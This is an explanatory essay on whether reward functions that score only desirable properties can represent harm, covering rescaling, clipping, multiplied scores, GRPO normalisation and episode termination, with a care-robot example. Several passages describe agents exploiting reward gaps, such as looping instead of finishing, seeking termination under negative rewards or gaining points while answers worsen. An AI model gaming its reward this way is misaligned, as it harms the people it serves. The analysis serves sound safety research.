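# Whether reward functions that score only desirable properties can represent harms

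## What the question asks and the terms it needs

For many AI systems, designers write a rule that scores what the system does, and training or planning then searches for behaviour that scores well. Some of these rules give credit only for good things. More of a good thing earns more points, none of it earns zero, and no term in the rule stands for anything bad. Whether such a rule can still represent harm is partly a mathematical question and partly a philosophical one, and experiments with trained systems also bear on it.

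A robot looks after a patient in a nursing home. Its designers score each day on comfort (a warm blanket, a raised pillow), company (minutes of conversation) and health (medicines taken, exercises done). No part of the score measures pain the robot causes. One morning the robot can lift the patient out of bed slowly or fast. The fast lift wrenches her shoulder but leaves time for a longer talk over breakfast. Either way, the day earns 3 points for comfort and 4 for health. Company earns 2 points after the slow lift and 3 after the fast one. The fast lift therefore scores higher, with a total of 10 against 9, even though it hurts her.

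Pain can still affect the total indirectly. If the shoulder is sore all afternoon and the patient skips her exercises, health drops by 2 and the fast lift ends the day on 8, behind the slow one. The total drops because she missed the exercises, so a wrench that hurts badly but fades by noon doesn't lower it.

### Rewards, policies and expected value

A reward function assigns a number to each step or output of an AI system. Training or planning is then used to make the total over the whole run large, not just the reward at the next step. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In a standard example from the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot that collects empty soda cans receives 0 most of the time and +1 for each can.

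A policy is a system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. Training changes the policy but normally leaves the reward function as the designers wrote it. The same textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, compares rewards to pleasure and pain and treats them as fixing which events are good or bad for the agent, meaning the system that learns. In the nursing home, the robot can receive a high reward while the patient has a sore shoulder. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates the designer, who has a goal, from the agent that pursues it, and notes that the designer may observe more than the agent does. A nurse can see the patient wince, but if the wince doesn't change the reward, it doesn't affect what the robot learns from that reward. The reward is a proxy, meaning the objective a system receives rather than what its designers care about.

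A utility function assigns a number to each whole outcome, and the preferred choice is the one with the highest expected utility. To find a choice's expected utility, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead, the order is the same, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because leaving it now has an expected utility of 4.4 and taking it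 has 4.

The same calculation applies to the lift. Suppose the fast lift always hurts, and that with probability p the soreness lasts long enough that the patient misses her exercises. The expected score of the fast lift is 10 − 2p, while the slow lift always scores 9. The fast lift has the higher expected score whenever p is below one half, and the calculation does not include the pain itself, which is certain.

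Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. The hypothesis does not limit which events can receive a reward or whether that reward is positive or negative, so designers who score only desirable properties give up some of the freedom it allows.

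### Which properties, and which numbers

A goods-only specification is a reward or utility function that scores only good properties, each counted from zero (absent) upward. The care robot has one, and so does the can collector in its simplest form. A non-negative reward is one that never falls below zero, whatever properties it scores. "Goods-only" therefore describes what the designers chose to score, while "non-negative" describes only the resulting numbers. The two are easy to confuse because a goods-only specification normally produces totals of zero or more.

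OpenAI has trained language models with a reward that can never be negative but still drops sharply when an answer is harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this reward is calculated for answers to risky requests. One grader rates helpfulness from 0 to 1, another rates safety from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two. A perfectly helpful answer that seriously violates the safety policy earns 1 × 0 = 0. A refusal that points the user to something useful might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

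A reward function can include negative numbers without scoring harm. The textbook chapter on decision processes also describes a robot learning to escape from a maze, which often receives −1 for every step before it gets out. This penalty encourages the robot to escape quickly, but it doesn't represent harm, since a slow escape hurts nobody.

A property with a positive name can still measure a harm. A grader has to look for violations to assign a "safety" score, even though the name suggests a good counted from zero. A score for freedom from pain is likewise a score for pain with its direction reversed. A specification that includes such a property scores a harm, whatever the designers call it, and so is not goods-only.

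This kind of relabelling happens in ordinary design work. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives a procedure for turning a task description into reward terms. In its driving example, the objective "minimize passenger discomfort" becomes a measured variable called passenger satisfaction. Whether this variable still measures discomfort depends on its scale. If the lowest score means "no satisfaction", a bored passenger and a carsick one may get the same score. Shi and Knox also restrict the weights on their variables to positive numbers by default, on the stated assumption that someone has already defined every variable so that more is better. This convention sets the direction of each variable but doesn't ensure that the list includes the harms.

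Some reward terms can be described as scoring either a desirable property or a harm. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, trained a policy that tells patients how many repetitions of an exercise to do. They reasoned that rewarding repetitions alone would lead the robot to push patients at the risk of injuring them. They therefore added a term based on the patient's own rating of effort, which is highest when the rating is 3 on a ten-point scale ("moderate") and decreases as the rating moves away from 3 in either direction. This term could be described as a reward for moderate effort or as a penalty for overwork and underwork, and the arithmetic would be the same.

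### Two senses of harm

The word "harm" covers two things that a goods-only specification treats very differently.

A lost good is harm understood as having less of something good than one had or would have had. For example, an employee who misses a promotion keeps the same job and salary and may have experienced nothing painful. She is worse off only compared with the pay and work she would otherwise have had.

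An intrinsic harm is something bad in itself, not only because a good is missing. A migraine is a typical example. It can take away good things, such as an afternoon's work or a dinner with friends, but it still hurts on a day with no plans, and most people would say that the pain is bad regardless of what it prevents. Many injuries combine both kinds of harm. The pain in the patient's wrenched shoulder is an intrinsic harm, and the exercises she misses are a lost good.

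Philosophers have long distinguished intrinsic harms from lost goods. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that the pleasures of food, drink and sex seem evil only because they result in pain and deprive us of future pleasures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002). The pain is an intrinsic harm, and the deprivation is a lost good. Aristotle also allowed that pain might be bad "without qualification" or bad because it impedes us.

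The same entry reproduces one of the longest lists of intrinsic goods that anyone has proposed, published by the philosopher William Frankena in 1973. It runs from life, health and pleasure through knowledge, beauty and friendship to freedom, peace and a good reputation. The entry adds that one could presumably draw up a corresponding list of evils. A designer who worked only from Frankena's list would produce a goods-only specification, though one item on that list, the just distribution of "goods and evils", does refer to evils. How much the second list would add depends on one's theory of what is bad in itself, and philosophers disagree about that.

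### Why designers score only goods

The most common reason for scoring only desirable properties is that they are easier to list. An agent can do damage in countless ways while pursuing a task's one intended result. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, give the example of a factory, where it may be easy to reward an agent for making a widget but hard to penalise every possible bad side effect. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes that the designer also has to specify how the system should behave in general, and typically revises the specification several times. In practice, people write the prohibitions by hand, as constraints or negative rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes these as usually incomplete, and warns that more capable systems will be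 better at finding the gaps.

Turner and colleagues want designers to be able to state only what an agent should do. Their method adds an automatic penalty for changes in the agent's ability to achieve other, randomly generated goals. The designer specifies only the good result, but the method still relies on a negative term.

Designers also score success because it is what they want, and standard advice encourages this. The textbook chapter on decision processes recommends using the reward to convey what one wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces, for example, might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A designer who follows this advice may hesitate to add a term for gentle lifting because gentleness seems to be part of the "how", although for the patient it is surely part of the "what". The chapter is not strict about this, and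 suggests that one might give the can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it.

People who build care robots have mostly concluded that rewarding success alone is not enough. *Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) simulates tasks such as helping a person to drink. The reward for that task gives credit for bringing the cup to the mouth, tilting it and pouring in the water, and subtracts points for spilling water on the person or pressing too hard. Without the subtractions, the task would be scored in much the same way as the robot in the nursing home.

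*A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper, gives some idea of what a success score can miss. It tested controllers for a simulated bathing robot that had to touch, push or scrub parts of a person's body. The best controller completed 102 of 140 trials. When the researchers also required it to touch the correct part of the body and stay under a force limit, only 79 trials still counted as successes, a drop of more than a fifth. They set the limits cautiously, at 35% of the force at which published measurements place the onset of pain, so a trial that failed the check would not necessarily have hurt anyone.

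That test concerned evaluation. In *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning*, Williams, Peiros and colleagues (2026) changed the reward used in training. They trained a policy to roll a motionless patient from front to back, with points for finishing and deductions for, among other things, bending or twisting the spine. On five simulated bodies, the policy completed 85.3% of rolls, and 70.2% were both complete and within the safety limits. When they removed the spinal deduction and trained again, the new policy completed 59.1% of rolls, none within the limits, and the average deviation of the spine rose from about 7.6 to 15.4 degrees. The other deductions stayed in place, so the experiment isolates the effect of dropping one harm from the score but does not test a goods-only specification. The drop in completion suggests that the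 spinal deduction had also been helping the robot complete rolls.

### Three answers

One answer is yes, because a bad outcome doesn't need a negative number. It only needs a lower number than the alternatives, as getting wet has in both versions of the umbrella case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), its entry on rivals to expected utility, compares utility scales to temperature scales, where −10 degrees Celsius is the same temperature as 14 degrees Fahrenheit. Rescaling of this kind can often remove every minus sign without changing any choice, though it sometimes fails. This answer assumes that the harm already affects the score.

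Another answer is no, because the properties being scored may leave out the harm. Suppose that a score depends only on comfort, company and health. Two days that match on all three must then receive the same score, even if the patient spent one of them in pain. In symbols, if U(x) = f(g₁(x), …, gₙ(x)), where each g measures one good, then outcomes with equal g's have equal U, whatever f is. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives a well-known example in which a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Changing the size of the reward for moving the box would not help, because the reward still would not depend on whether the vase is knocked over.

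These answers are compatible, since one is about numbers and the other is about properties. The remaining answer is that it depends on what harm is. If every harm is the loss of some good, a complete list of goods would capture every harm, and the care robot's designers just made their list too short. If some harms are bad in themselves, a longer list would capture them only when they also deprived the patient of a good on the list. The migraine on the empty day is the hard case, because it is unclear whether that day lacks any good other than the absence of pain.

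## When negative numbers can be removed and when harm disappears

The patient in the nursing home could spend the afternoon in one of four states. If she is content, she has 5 units of pleasure and no pain. If she is unconscious, she has neither. If she is in agony, she has 8 units of pain and no pleasure. If she is in the same agony but a favourite song is on the radio, she has 8 units of pain and 1 unit of pleasure. Suppose the utility of each state is its pleasure minus its pain. The table shows this utility and three other ways to score the states.

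| State | Pleasure | Pain | Pleasure − pain | Pleasure − pain + 8 | Pleasure only | Pleasure − pain, clipped at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 5 | 0 | 5 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Unconscious | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Agony | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agony with a small pleasure | 1 | 8 | −7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Adding 8 to every utility removes the minus signs and keeps the four states in the same order. Scoring pleasure alone also avoids minus signs, but it ranks agony with a song above unconsciousness. Clipping replaces every negative number with zero, which gives unconsciousness and both kinds of agony the same score.

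### Rescaling a utility function

Adding 8 is a rescaling. In general, a rescaling turns a utility function U into aU + b, where a is a positive number and b is any constant. It preserves choices under uncertainty as well as the order of the outcomes. Suppose that a choice leads to outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

Σ pᵢ(aU(xᵢ) + b) = a Σ pᵢU(xᵢ) + b.

The expected utility of every choice goes through the same rescaling, so whichever choice was best before is still best.

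For example, a doctor can sedate the patient, which leaves her unconscious, or operate, which leaves her content with probability p and in agony otherwise. Operating has the higher expected utility when 5p − 8(1 − p) > 0, that is, when p is above 8/13, or about 62%. Adding 8 to the utility of every state changes the condition to 13p > 8, which gives the same threshold.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's choices among gambles meet four consistency conditions, those choices determine a utility function up to a rescaling. The choices alone do not determine which outcome should receive the number 0.

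If a utility function U has a lowest value m, then U − m is never negative and leads to the same choices. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build non-negative utilities into their theory. They extend AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, so that it can pursue any continuous utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. Such a function is bounded, so requiring it to be non-negative doesn't rule out any pattern of choice. Negative rewards at individual steps do matter in their setting, because an algorithm can approximate the agent's expected total reward from below when the lowest possible reward is zero, but generally can't when rewards can be negative.

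Rescaling fails when U has no lower bound. If each day of agony counts −1 and the number of days n has no limit, any rescaling gives b − an, which is negative once n exceeds b/a. Other functions, such as e⁻ⁿ, are always positive and keep the outcomes in the same order, but they can change choices between gambles. One certain day of agony has utility −1, which is better than a coin toss between no days and three days, with an expected utility of −1.5. Under e⁻ⁿ the coin toss is better, because it is worth about 0.52 and the certain day about 0.37.

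*Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) uses a conversion of this kind in a planning algorithm that needs positive rewards. The algorithm first standardises the rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then replaces each standardised value z with eᶻ if z is zero or below, and with 1 + ln(1 + z) otherwise. A coin toss between standardised values of −3 and 2 averages −0.5, so it is worse than a certain 0. After the conversion, the coin toss averages about 1.07 and the certain 0 becomes 1, so an agent that maximised expected value on the converted scale would take the coin toss.

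Rewards without a lower limit occur in practice. In *LongR* (2026), a method for training language models to reason over long texts, one part of the reward is capped at 1 but can fall without limit.

### Rescaling the rewards used in training

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards over many steps, so the equivalent of a rescaling is a little more complicated. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates an earlier theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when a combination of three changes can turn one into the other. Two of these changes are multiplying every reward by the same positive number and moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

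The remaining change, potential shaping, gives each state a number called its potential. The designer adds the new state's potential to the reward for each move, discounted slightly because it comes later, and subtracts the old state's potential. Over a whole run the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that potential shaping and positive scaling together correspond exactly to rescalings of the total reward.

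Adding the same constant c to every step's reward is a special case of potential shaping if the run never ends. With a discount factor γ below 1, which shrinks later rewards, the constant raises every total by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). If the agent's behaviour can end the run early, the constant changes what the agent learns. For the walking robots in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), a small constant encouraged longer runs.

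The training of language models often removes the zero point altogether. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one. It subtracts the group's average reward μ and divides by the standard deviation σ. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If a designer replaces each reward R with aR + b, the average becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. *MO-GRPO* (2025) gives the short calculation:

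((aR + b) − (aμ + b)) / aσ = (R − μ) / σ.

Scoring a wrong answer −1 and a right one 0 gives the same advantages as scoring them 0 and 1. *ViRA* (2026) proves that the advantages stay the same even if rewards are rescaled differently for each group of answers. *SetGRPO* (2026) tested this numerically by applying four rescalings to stored answers while holding the model fixed, and found no systematic change in the training signal.

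GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so it can make a model less likely to give an answer even when no reward is negative. An answer with a reward of 0.1 in a group averaging 0.5 has a negative advantage. But two answers in the same group with the same reward have the same advantage, so subtracting the average can't recover information about a harm that the reward omits.

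Some related methods do depend on the zero point. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) computes advantages by dividing each reward's difference from the average by the average reward, instead of by the standard deviation. If half the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, the advantages are 1 and −1. Adding 1 to every reward shrinks them to 1/3 and −1/3.

A rescaling also has to apply to the whole score. Multiplying only the patient's pleasure by 10 would give agony with a song a score of 10 − 8 = 2, ranking it above unconsciousness. Similarly, *MO-GRPO* proves that when a training reward is the sum of two objectives that favour different answers, rescaling the objectives separately can reverse which answer GRPO prefers.

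### What a sum of goods leaves out

A goods-only specification commonly takes the form of a weighted sum:

U = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ.

Each gᵢ measures one good, starting at 0 when that good is absent, and each weight wᵢ is zero or more. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses this kind of sum to train a language model. Its reward has nine components, each between 0 and 1. Eight check the form of the output, and the ninth is a quality score from another language model. The designers wanted non-negative rewards so that the policy would keep moving toward the best answers in each group, even early in training when all of them are imperfect. With GRPO's formula, subtracting a constant from every reward would leave this effect unchanged. One component includes a small deduction for stray text after the answer, so the reward doesn't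 score only goods.

Under this formula, no outcome can score below the empty one, in which every good is absent and the score is 0. Each product wᵢgᵢ is zero or more, so the sum is too. The patient's agony therefore can't rank below unconsciousness, however severe it is.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues describe a similar problem in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, using a small grid with a goal square and a fire. If the task is only to reach the goal as quickly as possible, its description doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves its starting square. They argue that a task description should also be able to rank failures.

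A reward with many levels can also fail to distinguish degrees of damage. *Call Neighbours Yourself* (2026) trains a model to answer questions by exploring a graph. A correct answer in the right format earns 1.0, and lesser achievements earn 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1. The designers chose these numbers only to rank the achievements. Anything else earns 0, however much damage it does. Designers can score some failures below zero, as in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), where a model that never submits a program receives −1.5.

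Therefore, a harm also has no effect on the score if it leaves the goods unchanged, as with the two days that matched on comfort, company and health. The patient scores 0 both when unconscious and when in agony, and no choice of weights can give the two states different scores.

Adding up scores loses some information even about desirable properties. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it "profile aliasing" when answers with different strengths and weaknesses receive the same total. For example, a day with 4 points for comfort and 2 for company has the same total as a day with 2 for comfort and 4 for company. A designer who notices this can change the weights, but that doesn't help with pain that nobody measured, because it has no weight.

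Finally, any small good outweighs any unscored harm. Suppose outcome y is the same as outcome x except for a harm of size h and a small extra amount ε of one good with a positive weight wᵢ. Then U(y) − U(x) = wᵢε, which is above zero and does not depend on h. Scoring pleasure alone therefore ranks agony with a song above unconsciousness, whether the pain is 8 or 8,000.

The extra good doesn't have to be certain. If the patient is sure to be in agony and the song has only a 1% chance of playing, the expected score is 0.01, which is still higher than the score for unconsciousness. In the doctor's choice between sedation and surgery, operating scores higher whenever 5p > 0, so any chance of contentment is enough to favor it, whereas the original utilities required a 62% chance.

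GRPO can turn a very small difference in goods into a large difference in the training signal, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. *ViRA* gives the example of twelve answers, eleven with the same reward and one with slightly less. The lower answer's advantage is −3.32, however small the shortfall. By the same arithmetic, an answer that is slightly better than eleven equal ones receives +3.32, even if it also causes an unscored harm. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses groups in which every attempt at a task has failed and a small bonus accounts for most of the remaining differences in reward. The normalisation then cancels the bonus's small coefficient, so a term that the designers meant as a hint determines most of the training signal.

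### Clipping at zero

Clipping replaces a score U that counts harm with max(0, U). Subtracting b and dividing by a recovers U from a rescaled score aU + b, but clipping can't be undone because the clipped score is 0 whether the patient was unconscious or in agony.

In the operation example, clipping raises the score for agony from −8 to 0, the same as unconsciousness, so the doctor should operate whenever 5p > 0. A 1% chance of contentment would then justify a 99% chance of agony, even though the designers included pain in the score.

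When negative scores are clipped to 0, pain can still lower the patient's score, but only by as much as the pleasure she has. If she has 10 units of pleasure, pain of 8 lowers her score from 10 to 2, and pain of 10 or 50 lowers it to 0. Clipping therefore hides the most harm in states where the patient has little pleasure.

Some standard tools restrict rewards. LeggedGym-Ex, a library for training walking robots, uses only positive rewards by default, according to its *legged robot config* documentation. Early work on Atari video games limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same training settings would suit games with very different scores. As *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out, the agent then cannot distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. The same applies to losses of 1 and 1,000.

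Clipping can still help training, especially when a few extreme values would otherwise dominate it. *LongR* tested a floor of −1 on the part of its reward that had no lower limit. The model's overall score on a test of long-text reasoning rose modestly, from 36.23 to 36.98, with gains in all five subsets. That floor still allowed some negative values. How much information a floor destroys depends on where it is set, and a floor of −8 would change nothing for the patient.

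A reward floor can also make learning harder by erasing differences among poor attempts. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) used a simulated walking task with rewards between 0 and 1, and set every reward below a threshold to 0 to make exploration harder. A robot that was slightly closer to walking then no longer earned more than one lying on the ground.

### Credit for the absence of harm

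Instead of subtracting pain, a designer can give credit for freedom from pain, measured as 8 − pain. The content and unconscious patients each earn 8, and the patient earns 0 in both kinds of agony. Adding pleasure gives 13, 8, 0 and 1, the same numbers as adding 8 to the original utilities, because

pleasure + (8 − pain) = (pleasure − pain) + 8.

In general, giving credit of w(M − h) for the absence of a harm h is the same as subtracting a penalty of wh and adding the constant wM. A specification can therefore represent harm using only positively worded properties and non-negative numbers, but it is then no longer goods-only. The unconscious patient has no pleasure but earns 8 points, which is why she scores higher than the patient in agony.

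*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from training language models, makes the same observation about a search agent whose reward mixed credits with penalties. The designers called them all points, although the agent earned some and only avoided losing others.

Credit for the absence of harm has to vary with the severity of the harm. Suppose a designer awards 1 point for a song, 8 for no pain, and 0 for any pain. A patient with a song and a mild headache scores 1, the same as a patient with a song and agony. Scores for self-driving software use a similarly coarse scale. *FlowR2A* (2026) describes the collision score in NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving software, which gives a car 0 if it causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. Knocking a cyclist's mirror and running the cyclist over therefore both score 0.

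M must also be at least as large as the worst harm that could occur. If M is 8 and pain rises to 12, the credit is 8 − 12 = −4. Stopping the credit at zero would make 12 units of pain count the same as 8. A designer can choose a larger M, but no M is large enough if the harm has no upper limit.

### Multiplying goods together

Designers sometimes multiply scores instead of adding them, as Yuan and colleagues did with helpfulness and safety. They usually do this so that a high score on one property cannot make up for a very low score on another. *SAIL-RL* (2025) compared the two approaches in training a model to reason about images. The reward covered whether the model was right to think at length, how well it reasoned and whether its answer was correct. The model reached 49.4% on a test of visual mathematics when these scores were multiplied and 46.1% when they were added. It also did better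 with multiplication on the two other tests.

If every factor is zero or more, so is the product, and a single factor of zero makes the product zero. Multiplying goods therefore gives the same minimum score as adding them, but more outcomes receive it.

The NAVSIM score, as *PlanWAM* (2026) sets it out, shows what happens at the floor:

collision × staying on the road × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

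A car that drives safely and comfortably with a progress score of 0.8 scores 11/12 overall, or about 0.92. A car that stays still without causing danger scores 7/12, or about 0.58. If the moving car hits a bollard, its collision score drops to 0.5 and its time-to-collision score to 0, for a total of 0.25. If it hits a cyclist, its total is 0. *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes that failing any one of the multiplied rules brings the score to zero, so a car that hits a cyclist and then mounts the pavement also scores 0. The formula ranks a crash below standing still because a stationary car gets credit for the absence of danger, but it can't rank the worst crashes against each other.

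Multiplication can even hide a harm that the score measures. If the patient's score is pleasure times freedom from pain, contentment scores 5 × 8 = 40, while unconsciousness (0 × 8), agony (0 × 0) and agony with a song (1 × 0) all score 0. Agony without a song scores the same as unconsciousness because the patient has no pleasure for the pain to reduce.

Keeping every factor above zero restores the order. With (1 + pleasure) × (9 − pain), the four states get rewards of 54, 9, 1 and 2. But these numbers are not a rescaling of the original utilities, so they lead to different choices between gambles. If p is the chance of success, the doctor should now operate when 54p + (1 − p) > 9, which requires p to be only above about 15%.

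Robot designers use a smoother version of the same idea. In *Walk These Ways* (2022), a four-legged robot earns a positive reward for moving at the requested speed. The penalties include collisions of its thighs and calves and pushing its joints past their limits. The designers worried that subtracting these penalties might lead the robot to give up on the task or end a run early, so they multiplied the task reward by e raised to 0.02 times the sum of the penalties, which is negative. A sum of −50 leaves the robot about 37% of its task reward, and −100 leaves about 14%. *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping* (2024) uses a similar formula because a robot trained on a plain sum of rewards and penalties might learn to avoid penalties by standing still instead of jumping.

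Both formulas distinguish degrees of damage as long as the robot receives some reward for the task. But the total never falls below zero, so even a very damaging movement scores above an outcome with no task reward. This may be acceptable for a robot that might scrape its own leg, if it gets the robot to move. For the care robot, however, a lift that achieved anything would score above no lift, no matter how painful it was.

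*SCOPE-RL* (2026) takes the same approach to penalties in training a model to reason. For a correct answer, the reward starts with the share of useful steps. Each kind of flawed step, such as repetition or error, multiplies the reward by 1 − λr, where r is the share of steps with that flaw and λ is below 1, so no single kind of flaw can reduce the reward to 0. Removing these penalties lowered the share of useful steps from 64.5% to 61.0% and average accuracy from 66.4% to 60.9%. The penalties do not apply to incorrect answers, which receive 0 whether their reasoning contains one error or twenty.

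The search agent in *What Broke & Why* shows how fixing another problem can remove penalties in this way. Under a plain weighted sum, the agent collected points for good search habits while its answers got worse. The designers then multiplied all the terms for search habits by a factor that is zero when the answer is completely wrong and rises as the answer improves. This removed the credit for good habits from completely wrong answers, but it also removed the penalties for repeated and excessive searches, which were among the multiplied terms. A completely wrong answer now earns 0 whether it follows one pointless search or fifty.

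## Why the zero point matters when steps, lives or people can be added or ended

Adding 8 to the utility of each of the patient's four states changed no choices, because every choice led to exactly one afternoon. The same change matters when the number of afternoons can vary. Suppose the patient is in agony with her favourite song on the radio, and a drug would keep her alive in that condition for ten more days. On the original scale, pleasure minus pain, each extra day counts −7, so the drug lowers the total by 70. If 8 is added for every day she lives, each extra day counts 1, and the drug raises the total by 10. Days after her death count 0 on both scales, because the 8 is added only for days she lives.

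If one option adds up n terms and another adds up m, adding a nonzero constant c to every term changes the difference between their totals by c(n − m), so the difference stays the same only when n and m are equal.

Even with discounting, subtracting a constant from the reward at each step can change which action is best. Take an agent that receives +1 at every step until it ends the episode (one run of the task) and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and ending at once is worth 0. If the designer subtracts 2 from the reward for each step, continuing is worth −10 and ending is still worth 0, so the agent now does best to end the episode. To restore the original ranking, the designer must also subtract 2 for every step after the end. Ending at once is then worth −20, and continuing is better by 10, as before.

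A goods-only specification gives each step a score of zero or more, and gives zero once the episode has ended. Ending an episode can therefore never score higher than continuing it, however much harm continuing causes. If the care robot earns a point for each minute of conversation and nothing once the patient falls asleep, it earns more by keeping her awake.

### Death as a reward of zero

Sometimes nobody has chosen the zero point. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, predicts what it will observe by weighing every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. Some of these hypotheses stop making predictions, so the probabilities of AIXI's possible next observations can add to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying, since a dead agent observes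 nothing. They prove (Theorem 5) that an agent maximising expected reward behaves exactly as if it had that chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

Their next results concern AIμ, a version of AIXI that already knows how its surroundings work. An action that leads to certain death has value 0. If rewards are never negative, any action with a nonzero value is worth more than that, so AIμ avoids certain death when such an action is available (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every way of staying alive is worth less than 0, so AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8). Shifting rewards from a range of 0 to 1 to a range of −1 to 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible result to the best. A designer can prevent this by including death in the model as an explicit state and shifting its reward along with the others.

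Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent receiving them would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so. They add that such an agent would also be dangerous. AIXI, however, has to learn about its surroundings and can never observe its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that its surroundings are safe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the course it actually follows shrinks to zero, even when the danger is real.

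Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what happens next, and study an agent that assumes the worst continuation. When rewards are never negative and can be 0, the worst continuation gives 0 forever, so the agent's values are the same as if the missing probability counted as 0. Otherwise they can differ. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending everything before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the end counts as 0. But the lowest reward in this example is 1, so an agent that assumes the worst continuation still expects at least 1 at every step, plus an extra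 1 for each step it survives. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

Under this interpretation, every possible future has the same number of steps, so adding a constant to the rewards no longer changes any choice. When rewards are negative, the worst continuation is the most negative one, so AIμ no longer has a reason to seek death. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism. If a system really can stop, someone still has to assign a utility to histories that end.

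### Imitating an expert

The same problem arose in practice in imitation learning, where an agent learns from recordings of an expert. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method from 2016, a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Two reward formulas were common: −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative. At D = 0.5, they give about +0.69 and −0.69.

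Both formulas rise with D, so they agree about which steps are better. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that GAIL implicitly gives an ended episode a reward of 0, so the positive formula rewards the agent for surviving and the negative one penalizes it for continuing. They froze an untrained discriminator at 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward, and trained a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without having seen the expert, the robot reached about a third of the expert's score, more than a robot trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

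A survival bonus can discourage an agent from finishing its task. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for anything else. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and receive a final R. It can also make a wrong move, go back, and repeat this forever, for a discounted return of γR + γ³R + … = γR/(1 − γ²). Looping has the higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.62, and at 0.9 its return is 4.7 times as high. They therefore favour a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. If a wrong move receives −R instead of 0, the return from looping is −R/(1 + γ), and finishing is always better.

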